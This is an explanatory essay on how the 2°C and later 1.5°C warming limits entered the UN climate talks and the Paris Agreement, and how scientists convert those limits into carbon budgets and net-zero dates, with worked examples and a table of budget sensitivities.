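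In the accord, the leaders justified 2°C by "the scientific view" that warming should stay below it. The G8 had called this the "broad scientific view" at L'Aquila, but "broad" was dropped there within a day. With or without that word, the phrase was misleading, because the IPCC had told governments in 2001 that the decision involved a value judgement. The accord also limits the increase in "global temperature" to 2°C without mentioning the pre-industrial baseline.

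The full conference only "took note" of the accord, so it had no formal standing. At Cancún in December 2010, governments brought its main provisions into the convention's official decisions and again defined the limit as a rise in global average temperature above pre-industrial levels. They also agreed to consider a stricter limit of 1.5°C.

### Counting words

To see when temperature overtook other measures, Cointe and colleagues collected documents that negotiators produced in the UN talks, submissions to those talks from governments and other organisations, and outside material such as scientific papers, expert reports and G8 statements. They used a program developed with a laboratory at Sciences Po in Paris to count how often terms such as "2°C", "450 ppm" and "550 ppm" appeared over time and in different groups' texts.

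The phrase "long-term goal" spread first among scientists and other experts, between 2001 and 2006, and only later among negotiators. Mentions of 2°C and of concentrations followed similar paths until 2007–2008, when both dipped as the new talks began. After that, 2°C was suddenly mentioned more often than concentrations, and it was also much more common in texts by non-experts. By the time of the Copenhagen summit, the main draft agreement no longer included concentrations, and people who disliked 2°C were mostly proposing other temperatures, 1.5°C or 1°C.

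They acknowledge that the program was at an early stage, that it missed some synonyms and that the collection could have been fuller. They don't state how many texts it contained. A count treats an island state's attack on 2°C the same as a European endorsement, so it measures attention better than support. It is probably good enough to date the shift, and the negotiating texts are consistent with that timing, but explaining the shift requires other evidence.

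### A number with several uses

Their own explanation uses the idea of a "boundary object", from the sociology of science. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer used the term in a 1989 study of how amateurs and professionals worked together at a zoology museum in Berkeley. A boundary object is something that different groups share but use in their own ways. It is flexible enough to suit all of them and stable enough for them to recognise it as the same thing.

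Governments with different aims could all work with a temperature limit. For the EU, 2°C headed a list of targets that also included concentrations, a peak year for emissions and national cuts. Small island states used temperature to discuss climate damage and argued for a lower limit. The United States had neither rejected nor defended 2°C, and China and India would not accept obligations before rich countries had acted. All three could accept the limit as long as they did not have to accept the rest of the EU's list. Scientists also needed a benchmark for comparing scenarios, and 2°C gave them one.

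The temperature target could refer to warming since pre-industrial times or since 1990, and to warming by 2100 or after the climate had fully adjusted. For the same concentration of greenhouse gases, warming would be higher after full adjustment than in 2100. Negotiators often didn't specify which definition they were using, although scientific papers did.

Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because the 550 ppm figure was also ambiguous and governments didn't agree on it. It sometimes referred to carbon dioxide alone and sometimes to all greenhouse gases. A temperature target was easier for non-specialists to understand, and it left open the question that divided governments most, which was how much each of them would have to cut.

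### Was it a retreat?

Cointe and colleagues call 2°C the most readable of the available goals, but also "the vaguest and the least directly binding". Agreeing on it alone was a retreat from what governments had set out to do. They had gone to Bali for an emissions goal, and the EU had always presented 2°C together with a concentration, later adding dates and cuts. By the end of the Copenhagen conference, governments had dropped the emissions goal, the concentration, the dates and the cuts. In the International Business Times that July, Alden Meyer of the Union of Concerned Scientists had already called the 2°C goal progress, but a missed opportunity without clear targets for 2020 and 2050.

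One defense of the temperature goal is that governments could not have agreed on anything stronger. The record supports this for the two proposals they fought over. At L'Aquila, China and India rejected a 50% cut in global emissions by 2050, and the proposal failed again five months later. Rich countries would not accept a 40% cut in their own emissions by 2020. If negotiators had insisted on either, they would probably have ended up with no common goal.

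Another formulation might still have succeeded. Governments had agreed on emissions targets in 1997 by limiting them to a few countries and a short period. A weaker global cut, or one with the finance settled first, might have won agreement, but there is little sign that the leaders at L'Aquila seriously explored either. It is harder to judge whether a concentration limit could have succeeded. Governments had accepted concentrations in principle in Article 2, but a numerical limit would have fixed the total emissions to be shared out much more tightly than 2°C did, and the large developing countries had the same reason to resist it.

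The temperature limit also proved more useful than its critics had expected. Once countries had entered their pledges in the blank tables, scientists could compare the pledges with what 2°C required. The UN Environment Programme did so in 2010 and found that emissions in 2020 would be at least 5 billion tonnes too high.

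## How did 1.5°C enter the Paris Agreement and become the main reference?

Small island states never accepted 2°C as a safe limit, and at Cancún in 2010 they won a promise that governments would review that limit. Most governments still went to Paris in 2015 expecting to agree on 2°C alone. The agreement they reached also included 1.5°C, which many climate scientists thought was out of reach.

### "1.5 to stay alive"

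The campaign for 1.5°C began with doubts about 2°C. In 2008 the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), a negotiating bloc of about 40 countries, wanted to know whether it should ask for a stricter limit. It commissioned the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany to study the effects of 2°C of warming, as Webster recounts in *A brief history of the 1.5C target*. According to a former negotiator for Tuvalu, a Pacific state of low atolls, the study concluded that warming of more than 2°C would be "disastrous for Tuvalu".

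At the Poznań COP that December, 43 island states called for tougher goals than those under discussion. "We are not prepared to sign a suicide agreement," Selwin Hart of Barbados, a coordinator of the alliance, told Reuters (Doyle and Baczynska, 2008).

None of this pointed to 1.5°C in particular. The Atlantic's *1.5 Degrees Was Never the End of the World* describes the number as a reasonable half-step down from 2°C. That seems fair, since Tuvalu itself wanted warming to stay "well below" 1.5°C.

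In a September 2009 press release carried by Solomon Times (2009), the alliance paired its warming limit with a call for a concentration below 350 parts per million (ppm). The air already held about 387 ppm of carbon dioxide, so the islands were asking for the concentration to fall, while other governments were still arguing about where it should stop rising. With a climate sensitivity of 3°C, 1.5°C of warming corresponds to about 395 ppm of carbon dioxide if no other gas contributes. The 350 ppm limit left room for warming from methane and other gases.

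The same press release contained the slogan "1.5 to stay alive", which was more memorable than the concentration. By the Copenhagen COP that December, the campaign had a Caribbean song, badges, T-shirts and stickers, according to *Hot from the '1.5 to survive' camp at COP15* (2009), a blog post from DFID, the British development ministry.

At Copenhagen, Tuvalu caused an uproar by pressing for 1.5°C. Some blamed it for splitting the developing countries, because China and India did not support the lower limit. According to an account cited by Webster, Chinese delegates argued in the final hours for deleting the 1.5°C figure, and Mohamed Nasheed, president of the Maldives, replied, "How can you ask my country to go extinct?" The leaders settled on 2°C and promised to consider 1.5°C later.

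The 1.5°C limit then largely disappeared from public view. In October, Common Dreams (2015) complained that news agencies regularly left it out when they defined success in Paris. In the negotiations, however, the islands had won a review at Cancún that committed governments to examine between 2013 and 2015 whether 2°C was adequate, judged against Article 2 of the convention. The review would therefore finish as governments were completing a new treaty.

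### The Structured Expert Dialogue

In 2012 governments added a series of meetings called the Structured Expert Dialogue to the review, where delegates could question scientists directly. More than 70 experts took part between June 2013 and February 2015. Thirty came from the IPCC, and the others included staff of the World Health Organization, the World Bank, the International Energy Agency and regional bodies from the Caribbean, the Pacific and the Arctic. Delegates asked roughly 260 questions. Andreas Fischlin of Switzerland and Zou Ji of China ran the meetings and wrote up the results in the UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015).

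The experts began with the harm that 0.85°C of warming had already done. Warming had slowed the growth in wheat and maize yields, more trees were dying, and warm-water reefs were declining. Many people already faced effects they could not adapt to. At 2°C, some species would be unable to migrate fast enough to stay in suitable temperatures, the risk of mass coral bleaching would be very high, and the sea might eventually rise by more than a metre.

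Comparing 1.5°C with 2°C was harder because few researchers had studied the lower level. One of two workarounds suggested by the IPCC's experts was to use the effects expected in the 2030s, when warming would be around 1.5°C, as a stand-in for a world that stayed at 1.5°C. This works reasonably well for heatwaves but badly for sea level, which keeps rising for centuries after temperatures stop rising.

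The other workaround was a "unit of risk", meaning one step up a verbal scale, for example from "very low" to "low". Key risks were on average half a unit higher at 2°C than at 1.5°C. This measure was imprecise, and its steps, like the colours of the burning embers, came from expert judgement.

Some differences between 1.5°C and 2°C were more concrete. At 1.5°C, up to half of coral reefs might survive, sea-level rise might stay below a metre, and most species could keep pace with the changing climate. Meeting the lower limit would require the same technologies as meeting 2°C, but countries would have to deploy them faster and at higher cost, and remove more carbon dioxide from the air.

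Fischlin and Zou concluded that the 2°C "guardrail", the idea that everyone is safe up to 2°C of warming, was inadequate. People were already suffering serious harm well below 2°C, and at 2°C the poor and others with little capacity to adapt would face very high risks. The global summaries obscured these harms and risks by averaging over regions. People whose village is already losing its land may also reasonably judge a risk differently from officials in a distant capital.

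They proposed that governments treat 2°C as a "defence line" instead, an upper limit to defend stringently while aiming for less warming. They wrote that the science on 1.5°C was "less robust", but that "efforts should be made to push the defence line as low as possible".

The evidence for rejecting the 2°C guardrail was much stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement. The experts had presented ample evidence of serious harm to some people below 2°C, which was enough to reject the guardrail, but nothing they presented favoured 1.5°C over 1.4 or 1.7°C. Some of them also told delegates that a tolerable rate of change would be a better guide than a fixed threshold, much as the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases had argued in 1987. The facilitators nevertheless found that a temperature limit served its purpose well, and governments did not take up a limit on the rate.

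### Inside the room

Petra Tschakert, who had helped lead the IPCC's chapter on livelihoods and poverty, gave evidence at the Lima session in December 2014. Many delegates knew the IPCC's text almost by heart. They cited a page and chapter, read out a finding and asked an author to confirm it, which put the finding on the official record of the climate talks. Singapore's delegate used a question to establish that a risk the IPCC rated as moderate worldwide could already be catastrophic in one region. Brazil's delegate asked whether temperature was the only measure.

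Tschakert told them that the thresholds that matter to a community depend on local conditions, often on several pressures at once, and that a global average reflects those thresholds poorly. By the end, the experts broadly agreed that 2°C was not a safe limit, though it was up to governments to say so.

The same dispute had already reached the IPCC. When governments met in Yokohama in March 2014 to approve its summary on climate impacts, the new draft burning embers chart had dotted lines at 2°C and 4°C. St Lucia, with support from several other countries, asked for another at 1.5°C. Opponents objected that this would prescribe policy. IPCC scientists proposed lines at every half degree, but governments could not agree on that either and approved the chart without lines. St Lucia, Saudi Arabia and Bolivia did get a second temperature scale added to the chart, starting from pre-industrial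 times.

### Delay in Bonn

Governments discussed the dialogue's findings in Bonn in June 2015. *Is the 1.5C global warming goal politically possible?* (Yeo, 2015) describes Saudi Arabia leading the opposition, with support from China and India. The Saudi delegates raised procedural points, including the legal status of paper and digital documents. According to Third World Network, a group that follows the talks for developing countries, China objected that there was no basis for going through the draft line by line.

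Oil and gas made up about half of the Saudi economy, and China and India did not want a tighter limit to restrict poorer countries' growth. After two weeks, governments agreed on two short sentences that acknowledged the report and postponed further discussion until Paris. Saudi Arabia and China also had the words "final and factual" removed from the report's official description.

Fischlin advised supporters of 1.5°C "not to push it too much", because governments that thought it unfeasible might refuse to sign anything. The advice was sensible given what had just happened in Bonn, but the island states ignored it.

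### The bargaining in Paris

By the middle of the Paris COP, more than a hundred governments supported 1.5°C. Webster counted 106, and Climate Analytics' *Turning up the heat* (2015), by an adviser to St Lucia's government, put the number at 114. Most were poor countries with little power in the talks. The adviser recalled that negotiators from the big countries were surprised, even shocked, that 1.5°C had come up, although the islands had been putting it into drafts since 2011. Many island governments would not sign an agreement without it. Denis Lowe, the environment minister of Barbados, said that leaving it out would amount to rejecting his people's right to exist.

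The islands found richer allies through the High Ambition Coalition. Earsom's *It's not as simple as copy/paste* traces the group to May 2015, when the EU's climate commissioner, Miguel Arias Cañete, and Norway's climate minister convened a meeting. They invited Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, to chair it. The EU had been looking for partners among the smaller developing countries since larger powers sidelined it at Copenhagen.

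The coalition took shape over dinner at a Paris restaurant on 6 December, halfway through the talks. King, a journalist at Climate Home, lists envoys from the EU, the United States, Mexico, Colombia, Angola and several island states among the guests. The United States joined publicly three days later. The AFP news agency reported in *US joins 'ambition coalition' at UN climate talks* (2015) that the country seemed content with a core goal of less than 2°C but would accept a mention of 1.5°C. Brazil followed, and Canada and Australia joined late. E&E News' *Brazil breaks from longtime group, joins 'ambition' coalition* noted that China, India and South Africa stayed out.

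Members of the coalition wanted different things. The Marshall Islands cared most about 1.5°C, while the coalition's other demands included regular five-year reviews of national plans and stricter reporting, which China and India were resisting. By backing 1.5°C, the EU and the United States gained the support of a large bloc of developing countries in that dispute. This required little of them at the time, because no country had to change its existing pledge, even though those pledges put the world on course for around 3°C.

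Most accounts of the coalition come from its members, and they disagree about who deserves the credit. Cañete called it a European masterplan, others credited de Brum, and the High Ambition Coalition's website now says its members authored the 1.5°C target. Ian Fry, Tuvalu's envoy, had been at the dinner but told King that his country was not a member. Developing countries' support for 1.5°C mostly predated the coalition. The coalition probably added the consent of rich countries, which is also how Dean Bialek, one of the Marshall Islands' negotiators, described its role.

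Opposition continued until the end. Saleemul Huq, a Bangladeshi scientist who advised the least developed countries, recalled that "Saudi Arabia fought us tooth-and-nail" in *Dreaming the impossible dream*, a 2023 AFP report in Prothom Alo.

The final wording gave each side part of what it wanted. Governments that preferred 2°C got a goal that included that number and only required "pursuing efforts" towards 1.5°C, not achieving it. The islands got 1.5°C into the agreement's statement of purpose, where they could cite it for as long as the treaty lasted. "Well below 2°C" also matched the buffer that Fischlin and Zou had recommended, and it moved the firmer part of the goal closer to the islands' position, though the text didn't specify how far below 2°C warming had to stay.

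Governments may have found compensation harder to agree on than the temperature limit. A formal limit of 1.5°C would give vulnerable countries a reason to seek compensation if the rest of the world let warming exceed it. Governments stated in the decision accompanying the agreement that the agreement's article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation, which probably made the lower limit easier for rich countries to accept.

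### A report on a target that already existed

In that decision governments also invited the IPCC to produce a special report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and ways to stay within it. They had chosen the number before asking for the research, the reverse of the order with 2°C. Livingston and Rummukainen (2020), in *Taking science by surprise*, examine the special report as a case of the IPCC organising research as well as assessing it.

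Many climate scientists were uneasy. *Introducing 1.5*, from the Norwegian climate research centre CICERO, summarises three difficulties identified by the historian of science Hélène Guillemot: few studies of 1.5°C existed, with little time to produce more; governments would scrutinise every line; and many researchers found it problematic to work on a target they believed unattainable. Joeri Rogelj, a climate modeller who had contributed to the expert dialogue, told AFP at the time that staying below 1.5°C throughout the century would be "very hard -- if not impossible".

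In most scenarios that met the 1.5°C target, the temperature exceeded it for some decades and then came back down. *Define limits for temperature overshoot targets*, a comment in Nature Geoscience, warned that a 1.5°C goal could therefore weaken climate policy by making it acceptable to exceed a temperature limit temporarily.

The IPCC published its special report in October 2018. It found that half a degree made a large difference for some systems and a modest one for others:

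- Coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C.
- About 14% of the world's people would experience a severe heatwave at least once every five years at 1.5°C, and about 37% at 2°C.
- The sea would rise by 26 to 77 centimetres by 2100 at 1.5°C, and by about 10 centimetres more at 2°C. With the smaller rise, up to 10 million fewer people would be at risk.
- The Arctic Ocean would lose all its summer sea ice about once a century at 1.5°C, and at least once a decade at 2°C.

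The sea-level difference looks small compared with the uncertainty in the total, which spans half a metre. It matters more over time because the sea would also rise more slowly. Forster, in *1.5°C*, estimates that the rate would be roughly 30% lower.

The reef figures helped the islands' case by making 2°C look much worse, but hurt it by showing that 1.5°C would not protect most reefs. Three years earlier, the dialogue's experts had thought that half might survive at 1.5°C.

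At the Katowice COP that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. Governments welcomed its "timely completion" instead.

### What later assessments changed

In its next full assessment, the IPCC found larger differences between the two limits in some respects. It estimated in 2021 that a heat extreme that used to occur once in 50 years would occur about every six years at 1.5°C and every three and a half years at 2°C. It also estimated that over the next 2,000 years the sea would rise by two to three metres if warming stopped at 1.5°C and by two to six metres if it stopped at 2°C, so most of the difference in sea level would come after this century.

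In 2022 the IPCC judged that high risks begin at lower temperatures than it had thought in 2014. This strengthened the case against 2°C, but it also made 1.5°C look less safe than it had when governments adopted it. Forster points to research suggesting that the West Antarctic ice sheet could collapse even at current levels of warming. The climate scientist Andy Reisinger told RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that it is hard to determine the temperatures at which tipping points occur, but that the collapse of coral reefs is one "where we know it's at about 1.5 degrees".

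### From Glasgow to Belém

In the Glasgow Climate Pact of November 2021, governments recognised that the effects of climate change would be much lower at 1.5°C than at 2°C, and resolved "to pursue efforts to limit the temperature increase to 1.5°C". The commitment to "pursue efforts" was no stronger than in the Paris Agreement, but governments added the cut in carbon dioxide emissions that the IPCC had associated with 1.5°C, 45% by 2030 from 2010 levels, and gave no equivalent for 2°C. They also asked one another to strengthen their 2030 plans within a year.

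Governments kept the 1.5°C goal at the next COP, in Egypt in 2022, although Forster notes that only about 30 countries had strengthened their pledges by then. At Dubai in 2023 they encouraged each country to align its next plan with 1.5°C, and at Belém in 2025 they launched a "Belém Mission to 1.5". None of these decisions changed the text of the Paris Agreement, where the firmer commitment is still to "well below 2°C". But in practice 1.5°C had become the usual test of a national plan, and companies from Apple to Saudi Aramco claimed to be following it.

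The slogan had changed too. In 2009 it was about keeping the islands alive by limiting warming to 1.5°C. By the Glasgow summit the target itself was in danger, and the British hosts promised to "keep 1.5 alive".

### How did a nearly impossible target become the reference?

*A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) attributes the target's rise to "political calibration", in which climate science and climate politics come to depend on each other. The target began as a political demand by island states. Once it was in a treaty, governments could ask the IPCC to study it, and researchers had to work out scenarios that met it. Governments then cited the results at Glasgow as what science required. People could justify each step by pointing to the previous one, without having to show that the world was likely to meet the target.

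They see this as a continuation of the history of 2°C, which also passed back and forth between scientists and governments. But 1.5°C requires far more, so it exposes tensions that the 2°C target had partly hidden. RIFS (2025), a research institute in Potsdam, similarly calls 1.5°C scientifically based but "even more so a politically-made goal".

This account explains the timing well, but governments only decided which question scientists studied, not what they found. The Atlantic dismisses the special report's main finding as obvious, since more warming is always worse. The direction of the finding was obvious, but the IPCC still had to estimate its size, and it might have found that half a degree made little difference to reefs or to the number of people exposed to extreme heat.

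Soon after Paris, Huq offered a different explanation, telling AFP that getting 1.5°C into the agreement was "a moral target" and "the whip we will use to hit everybody on the back". He cared less about whether the world achieved it than whether it made governments move faster. On this view, the target expresses what the most exposed countries are owed, and a low chance of meeting it is not a reason to reject it, just as a high murder rate is not a reason to reject a law against murder.

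Rogelj moved towards a similar view. He had once called the 1.5°C target close to impossible, but by 2024 he was widely known for his work on it and declared in an essay for Project Syndicate that "1.5°C will never die" (Rogelj (2024)). He later argued in Science, with the lawyer Lavanya Rajamani, that crossing the limit increases states' duties to cut emissions and compensate for damage, according to Oxford Law Faculty's *Lavanya Rajamani co-authors article in 'Science' journal*. People suing governments already rely on the 1.5°C limit in court.

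The two explanations are compatible, because Cointe and Guillemot describe how the 1.5°C figure spread and Huq describes what its supporters wanted to use it for. Cointe and Guillemot also call the figure a "diplomatic weapon", which is close to Huq's image of a whip.

But supporters rarely presented 1.5°C only as a claim of justice. The St Lucian adviser insisted in 2015 that doubts about feasibility were political judgements, not scientific opinion. Years later, Scientific American reported that many experts were still reluctant to rule the target out publicly while it remained theoretically possible. The Economist's *The world is going to miss the totemic 1.5°C climate target* argues that treating it as attainable led many people to believe that political will alone could still deliver it. That belief probably gave the target some of its force, but unlike the moral claim, it depends on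 how much the world has warmed.

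## How is a temperature limit turned into emissions budgets and dates?

A carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit for a given chance of staying within a temperature limit. Forster and colleagues estimate that the budget at the start of 2026 was 130 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, and 1,050 billion tonnes for the same chance of staying below 2°C. At the current rate of about 42 billion tonnes a year, the 1.5°C budget would last about three years and the 2°C budget about 25.

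The method behind these figures dates from spring 2009, a few months before the large economies accepted the 2°C limit at L'Aquila. That limit already implied a figure for global emissions, but the leaders there could not agree on one.

### Why the total matters more than the timing

Until 2009, researchers usually converted a temperature to a concentration, a step that depends heavily on the uncertain climate sensitivity, and then to emissions. Two papers in the same issue of Nature that year skipped the concentration step. A team led by Myles Allen at Oxford ran simple models of the climate and the carbon cycle through a wide range of emission paths. They found that peak warming depended on the total amount of carbon dioxide emitted and hardly at all on when people emitted it. A trillion tonnes of carbon, or 3.67 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, would most likely cause peak warming of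 2°C from carbon dioxide alone, with a 5–95% range of 1.3 to 3.9°C. People had already emitted about half of that amount. REF's *Cumulative carbon emissions targets for climate policy*, a case study written for Britain's assessment of university research, counts the Allen team's paper as one of the two key papers behind the idea.

Warming is nearly proportional to cumulative carbon dioxide emissions because two effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the ocean and land absorb a smaller share of each extra tonne emitted, so more of it stays in the air. Once emissions stop, the ocean keeps absorbing carbon dioxide, which cools the surface, but it also takes up less and less heat, which warms the surface. In most models, these effects nearly balance, so the temperature stays roughly level for decades.

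The other paper, *Greenhouse-gas emission targets for limiting global warming to 2 °C* (Meinshausen and colleagues, 2009), included the other greenhouse gases and estimated how likely a given total of emissions is to take the world past 2°C this century. The researchers fitted a simple climate model with 82 adjustable settings to past temperatures and measurements of ocean heat. They ran about a thousand emission paths through 600 versions of the model that matched the record, and used the share of runs that passed 2°C as their estimate of the probability. Emitting 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2049 gave a 25% risk, and 1,440 billion tonnes gave a 50% risk.

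Meinshausen and colleagues calculated that the world would use up the smaller budget by 2027 if emissions stayed at the 2006 rate. Emissions have since averaged around 40 billion tonnes a year, slightly above that rate, so the budget is now nearly used up. Burning all proven reserves of coal, oil and gas would have released about 2,800 billion tonnes, so more than half would have to stay in the ground. They also tested the G8's idea of halving global emissions by 2050 and found a 12 to 45% risk of exceeding 2°C, depending on which published estimate of climate sensitivity they used.

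Emissions budgets predate the 2009 papers. The German Advisory Council calculated an emissions total from a temperature limit in 1995, and a question-and-answer sheet for one of the 2009 papers mentions an earlier report, *The Carbon Logic*, with a budget of 225 billion tonnes of carbon for returning to 1°C. The 2009 papers added evidence that a single budget would apply to almost any emissions path, and that scientists could estimate the peak warming from a given total better than the eventual warming at a given atmospheric concentration. This made a temperature limit usable, because governments could add up their planned emissions and compare the sum with the budget without first agreeing on a concentration. It also meant that carbon dioxide emissions had to fall to net zero, where removals balance remaining emissions, because otherwise the total and the warming would keep growing.

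### The formula, with two examples

The calculation starts from the warming still allowed and converts it into tonnes:

budget = (limit − warming so far − future warming from other gases − warming after emissions stop) ÷ warming per tonne

Forster and colleagues use average human-caused warming for 2016–2025, which was 1.24°C. They expect other gases and aerosols to add 0.10°C in a world that meets the 1.5°C limit, and their central estimate of warming after emissions stop is zero. Each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes about 0.45°C of warming. For 1.5°C, this gives:

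(1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 − 0) ÷ 0.45 = 0.36 trillion tonnes, or 360 billion

That amount runs from the middle of the decade, so they subtract the 213 billion tonnes people emitted between then and the end of 2025, and another 7 billion for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. This leaves 140 billion tonnes. The figure in the published table is 130 billion, presumably because of rounding.

The same calculation for 2°C needs a larger allowance for other gases, because the scenarios behind it cut methane less. Working backwards from the published budget implies an allowance of about 0.19°C:

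(2 − 1.24 − 0.19 − 0) ÷ 0.45 = 1.27 trillion tonnes, or 1,270 billion

Subtracting 220 billion tonnes leaves 1,050 billion. The 2°C limit is a third higher than the 1.5°C limit, but its remaining budget is eight times as large because most of the first 1.5°C of warming has already happened.

These budgets count emissions from January 2026. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects that total emissions for the year will reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes, even though fossil emissions fell slightly. That total is a third of the 1.5°C budget.

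### How far the answer moves

The Paris Agreement does not specify a probability of success, so whoever calculates a budget has to choose one. The table gives Forster and colleagues' budgets in billions of tonnes, and how long each would last with emissions of 42 billion tonnes a year.

| Chance of staying below the limit | 1.5°C budget | Years | 2°C budget | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 210 | 5 | 1,310 | 31 |
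| 50% | 130 | 3 | 1,050 | 25 |
| 67% | 80 | 2 | 860 | 20 |
| 83% | 30 | under 1 | 690 | 16 |

News reports usually give the emissions budget for an even chance of staying within the temperature limit. That is a lenient standard for a limit meant to prevent danger, because warming is as likely to exceed the limit as to stay within it.

These percentages cover only one source of uncertainty, the warming caused by each tonne. Another is whether temperatures will stay level after emissions stop. Including this second uncertainty, and averaging the results of two simple climate models, raises the even-odds budget for 1.5°C to 190 billion tonnes but cuts the two-in-three budget to zero and the 83% budget to minus 220 billion. A negative budget means people would have to remove carbon dioxide to get back under the limit.

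The allowance for other gases is partly a forecast about policy. The 1.5°C budget assumes that between 2020 and 2050 the world cuts methane emissions by about half, nitrous oxide by a fifth and sulphur dioxide by four fifths. Cutting sulphur dioxide adds to warming because the gas forms aerosols that cool the surface. Forster and colleagues estimate that the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide higher or lower depending on how successful the cuts in other emissions are. That is more than the whole 1.5°C budget.

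Researchers estimate the effect of these other emissions with simple climate models. *Assessing the size and uncertainty of remaining carbon budgets* (2023) found that switching between two common models, or between versions of them, changed the budget by 60 to 110 billion tonnes for 1.5°C and by 150 to 200 billion for 2°C.

The choice of baseline has a similar effect. At 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, 0.1°C of warming corresponds to about 220 billion tonnes. If governments measured warming from 1750, and the world had warmed by 0.1°C between then and the usual 1850–1900 baseline, the even-odds budget for 1.5°C would drop from 130 billion tonnes to about minus 90 billion. The 2°C budget would shrink by only a fifth.

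Small revisions can also leave the estimated budget almost unchanged after a year of emissions. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) explains that the 1.5°C budget stayed at 130 billion tonnes from one annual update to the next, although people had emitted about 42 billion tonnes in the meantime. Human-caused warming had risen less than scientists expected, which nearly offset the emissions. The Global Carbon Project's separate estimate fell from 170 billion tonnes in *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, 2026) to 150 billion in the next edition, a drop equal to about half a year's emissions.

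Estimates of past emissions also change. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the project raised its figures for past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because new research found that cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide than scientists had thought.

### The revision of 2017–2018

The most disputed change came soon after the Paris Agreement. The IPCC's previous assessment had given a budget of 400 billion tonnes from 2011 for a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C. By the start of 2016 about half had been used, leaving around 200 billion tonnes, or five years of emissions. In September 2017, Richard Millar and colleagues argued in Nature Geoscience that the remaining budget was more than 700 billion tonnes, or about 17 years of emissions.

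Millar and colleagues had changed the starting point of the calculation. The IPCC's figure came from complex climate models that simulated warming since the nineteenth century. When total carbon dioxide emissions in those models matched what people had actually emitted, the models were on average about 0.3°C warmer than the real world. Millar and colleagues started instead from measured warming, which they put at about 0.9°C, and calculated how much more carbon dioxide would add the 0.6°C remaining before 1.5°C. At the current estimate of warming per tonne, a gap of 0.3°C corresponds to roughly 670 billion tonnes, which is why the budget could grow so much.

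Some newspapers took the paper as an admission that scientists had exaggerated global warming, which the researchers denied. Other scientists objected, with better reason, to the temperature record that Millar and colleagues used. It had poor coverage of the Arctic, the fastest-warming region, and mixed air temperatures over land with water temperatures at sea. Both problems make past warming look smaller and the remaining budget larger.

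The IPCC's 2018 special report also started from recent measured warming, but its budget was smaller than Millar's. It gave 420 billion tonnes from the start of 2018 for a two-in-three chance, and 580 billion for an even chance. The old budget would have had only about 110 billion tonnes left by then. The report also gave budgets of 570 and 770 billion tonnes based on the mixed record of air and sea temperatures. The choice between these two reasonable measures of warming therefore changed the budget by about four years of emissions.

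Later revisions have mostly shrunk the budget. The IPCC's 2021 assessment put it at 500 billion tonnes from 2020 for an even chance of staying within the limit, about 370 billion more than the 2026 figure. Forster and colleagues attribute about 250 billion tonnes of that fall to emissions since 2020, another 100 billion to new estimates of the warming that aerosols have masked, and the rest mainly to recent warming that was faster than scientists had expected.

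Starting from measured warming is the better method, because a model's error about past warming need not carry over into its projections. But the 1.5°C budget will stay unstable whatever the method, because it is the difference between two large, uncertain numbers. This makes it a poor guide to how much time is left. The 2°C budget is less sensitive, and no revision has changed the conclusion that carbon dioxide emissions have to reach net zero.

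### From a budget to 2030 and 2050

An emissions budget sets a total but no dates. Researchers get the dates from integrated assessment models, which combine a simplified economy with energy, land use and climate. They enter assumptions about population, economic growth and the cost of each technology, along with a limit on emissions or warming. The model then searches for the cheapest way to stay within the limit over the century, and a simple climate model calculates the resulting temperature.

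For its 2018 report, the IPCC collected pathways that modelling teams had already published and sorted them by temperature. In 53 of them, warming stayed below 1.5°C or exceeded it by no more than about 0.1°C before falling back. Across this group, carbon dioxide emissions typically fell by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. In the middle half of the pathways, emissions fell by 40 to 60% over that period and reached net zero between 2045 and 2055. In pathways for 2°C, emissions fell by about 25% by 2030 and reached net zero around 2070.

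The dates roughly match the budget estimated at the time. Emissions were about 42 billion tonnes in 2018. If they had fallen to a little over 20 billion by 2030 and to zero by 2050, they would have totalled around 600 billion tonnes. That is slightly more than the even-odds budget of 580 billion, as expected from pathways that allow a small overshoot.

The dates also depend on several other assumptions. The models usually let cuts begin almost immediately in every country where they are cheap, as if the whole world paid the same price for carbon. They also discount future costs, so a dollar spent in 2060 counts for much less than a dollar spent now, which favors delaying the difficult cuts. Most of the pathways rely on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide. *The climate implications of failing to manage carbon* examines a later set of 1.5°C pathways and finds that the median net-zero date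 moves from 2050 to 2059 if 20% of the planned carbon management fails, and to 2092 if 30% fails.

The 45% figure also summarizes the pathways researchers happened to have published, and some teams contributed many more than others. A smaller cut would not necessarily make 1.5°C impossible, but governments wrote the figure into the Glasgow Climate Pact as if the temperature limit required it.

A simpler calculation shows how quickly such dates expire. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero, the total is half of what they would have been at a constant rate, so:

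years to net zero = 2 × budget ÷ current yearly emissions

With the 2018 budget of 580 billion tonnes, this gives about 28 years, so emissions would reach zero in 2045. With the 2026 budget of 130 billion, it gives six years, so they would reach zero in early 2032. For 2°C, the date is around 2075. Most governments that aim for 1.5°C still cite 2050, but if emissions fell in a straight line from 2026 to zero in 2050, they would total about 500 billion tonnes, which is Forster and colleagues' budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.7°C.

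Total emissions depend on the path as well as the end date. If emissions stayed at today's level until 2040 and then fell to zero by 2050, the total would be about 800 billion tonnes, enough for well over 1.8°C. A 2050 target should therefore be paired with one for 2030. A 2009 press release from the Potsdam climate institute (PIK), *On the way to phasing out emissions*, likewise combined the 1,000-billion-tonne budget with a path in which greenhouse gas emissions would fall to about 70% below 1990 levels by 2050, with almost no net carbon dioxide emissions after that.

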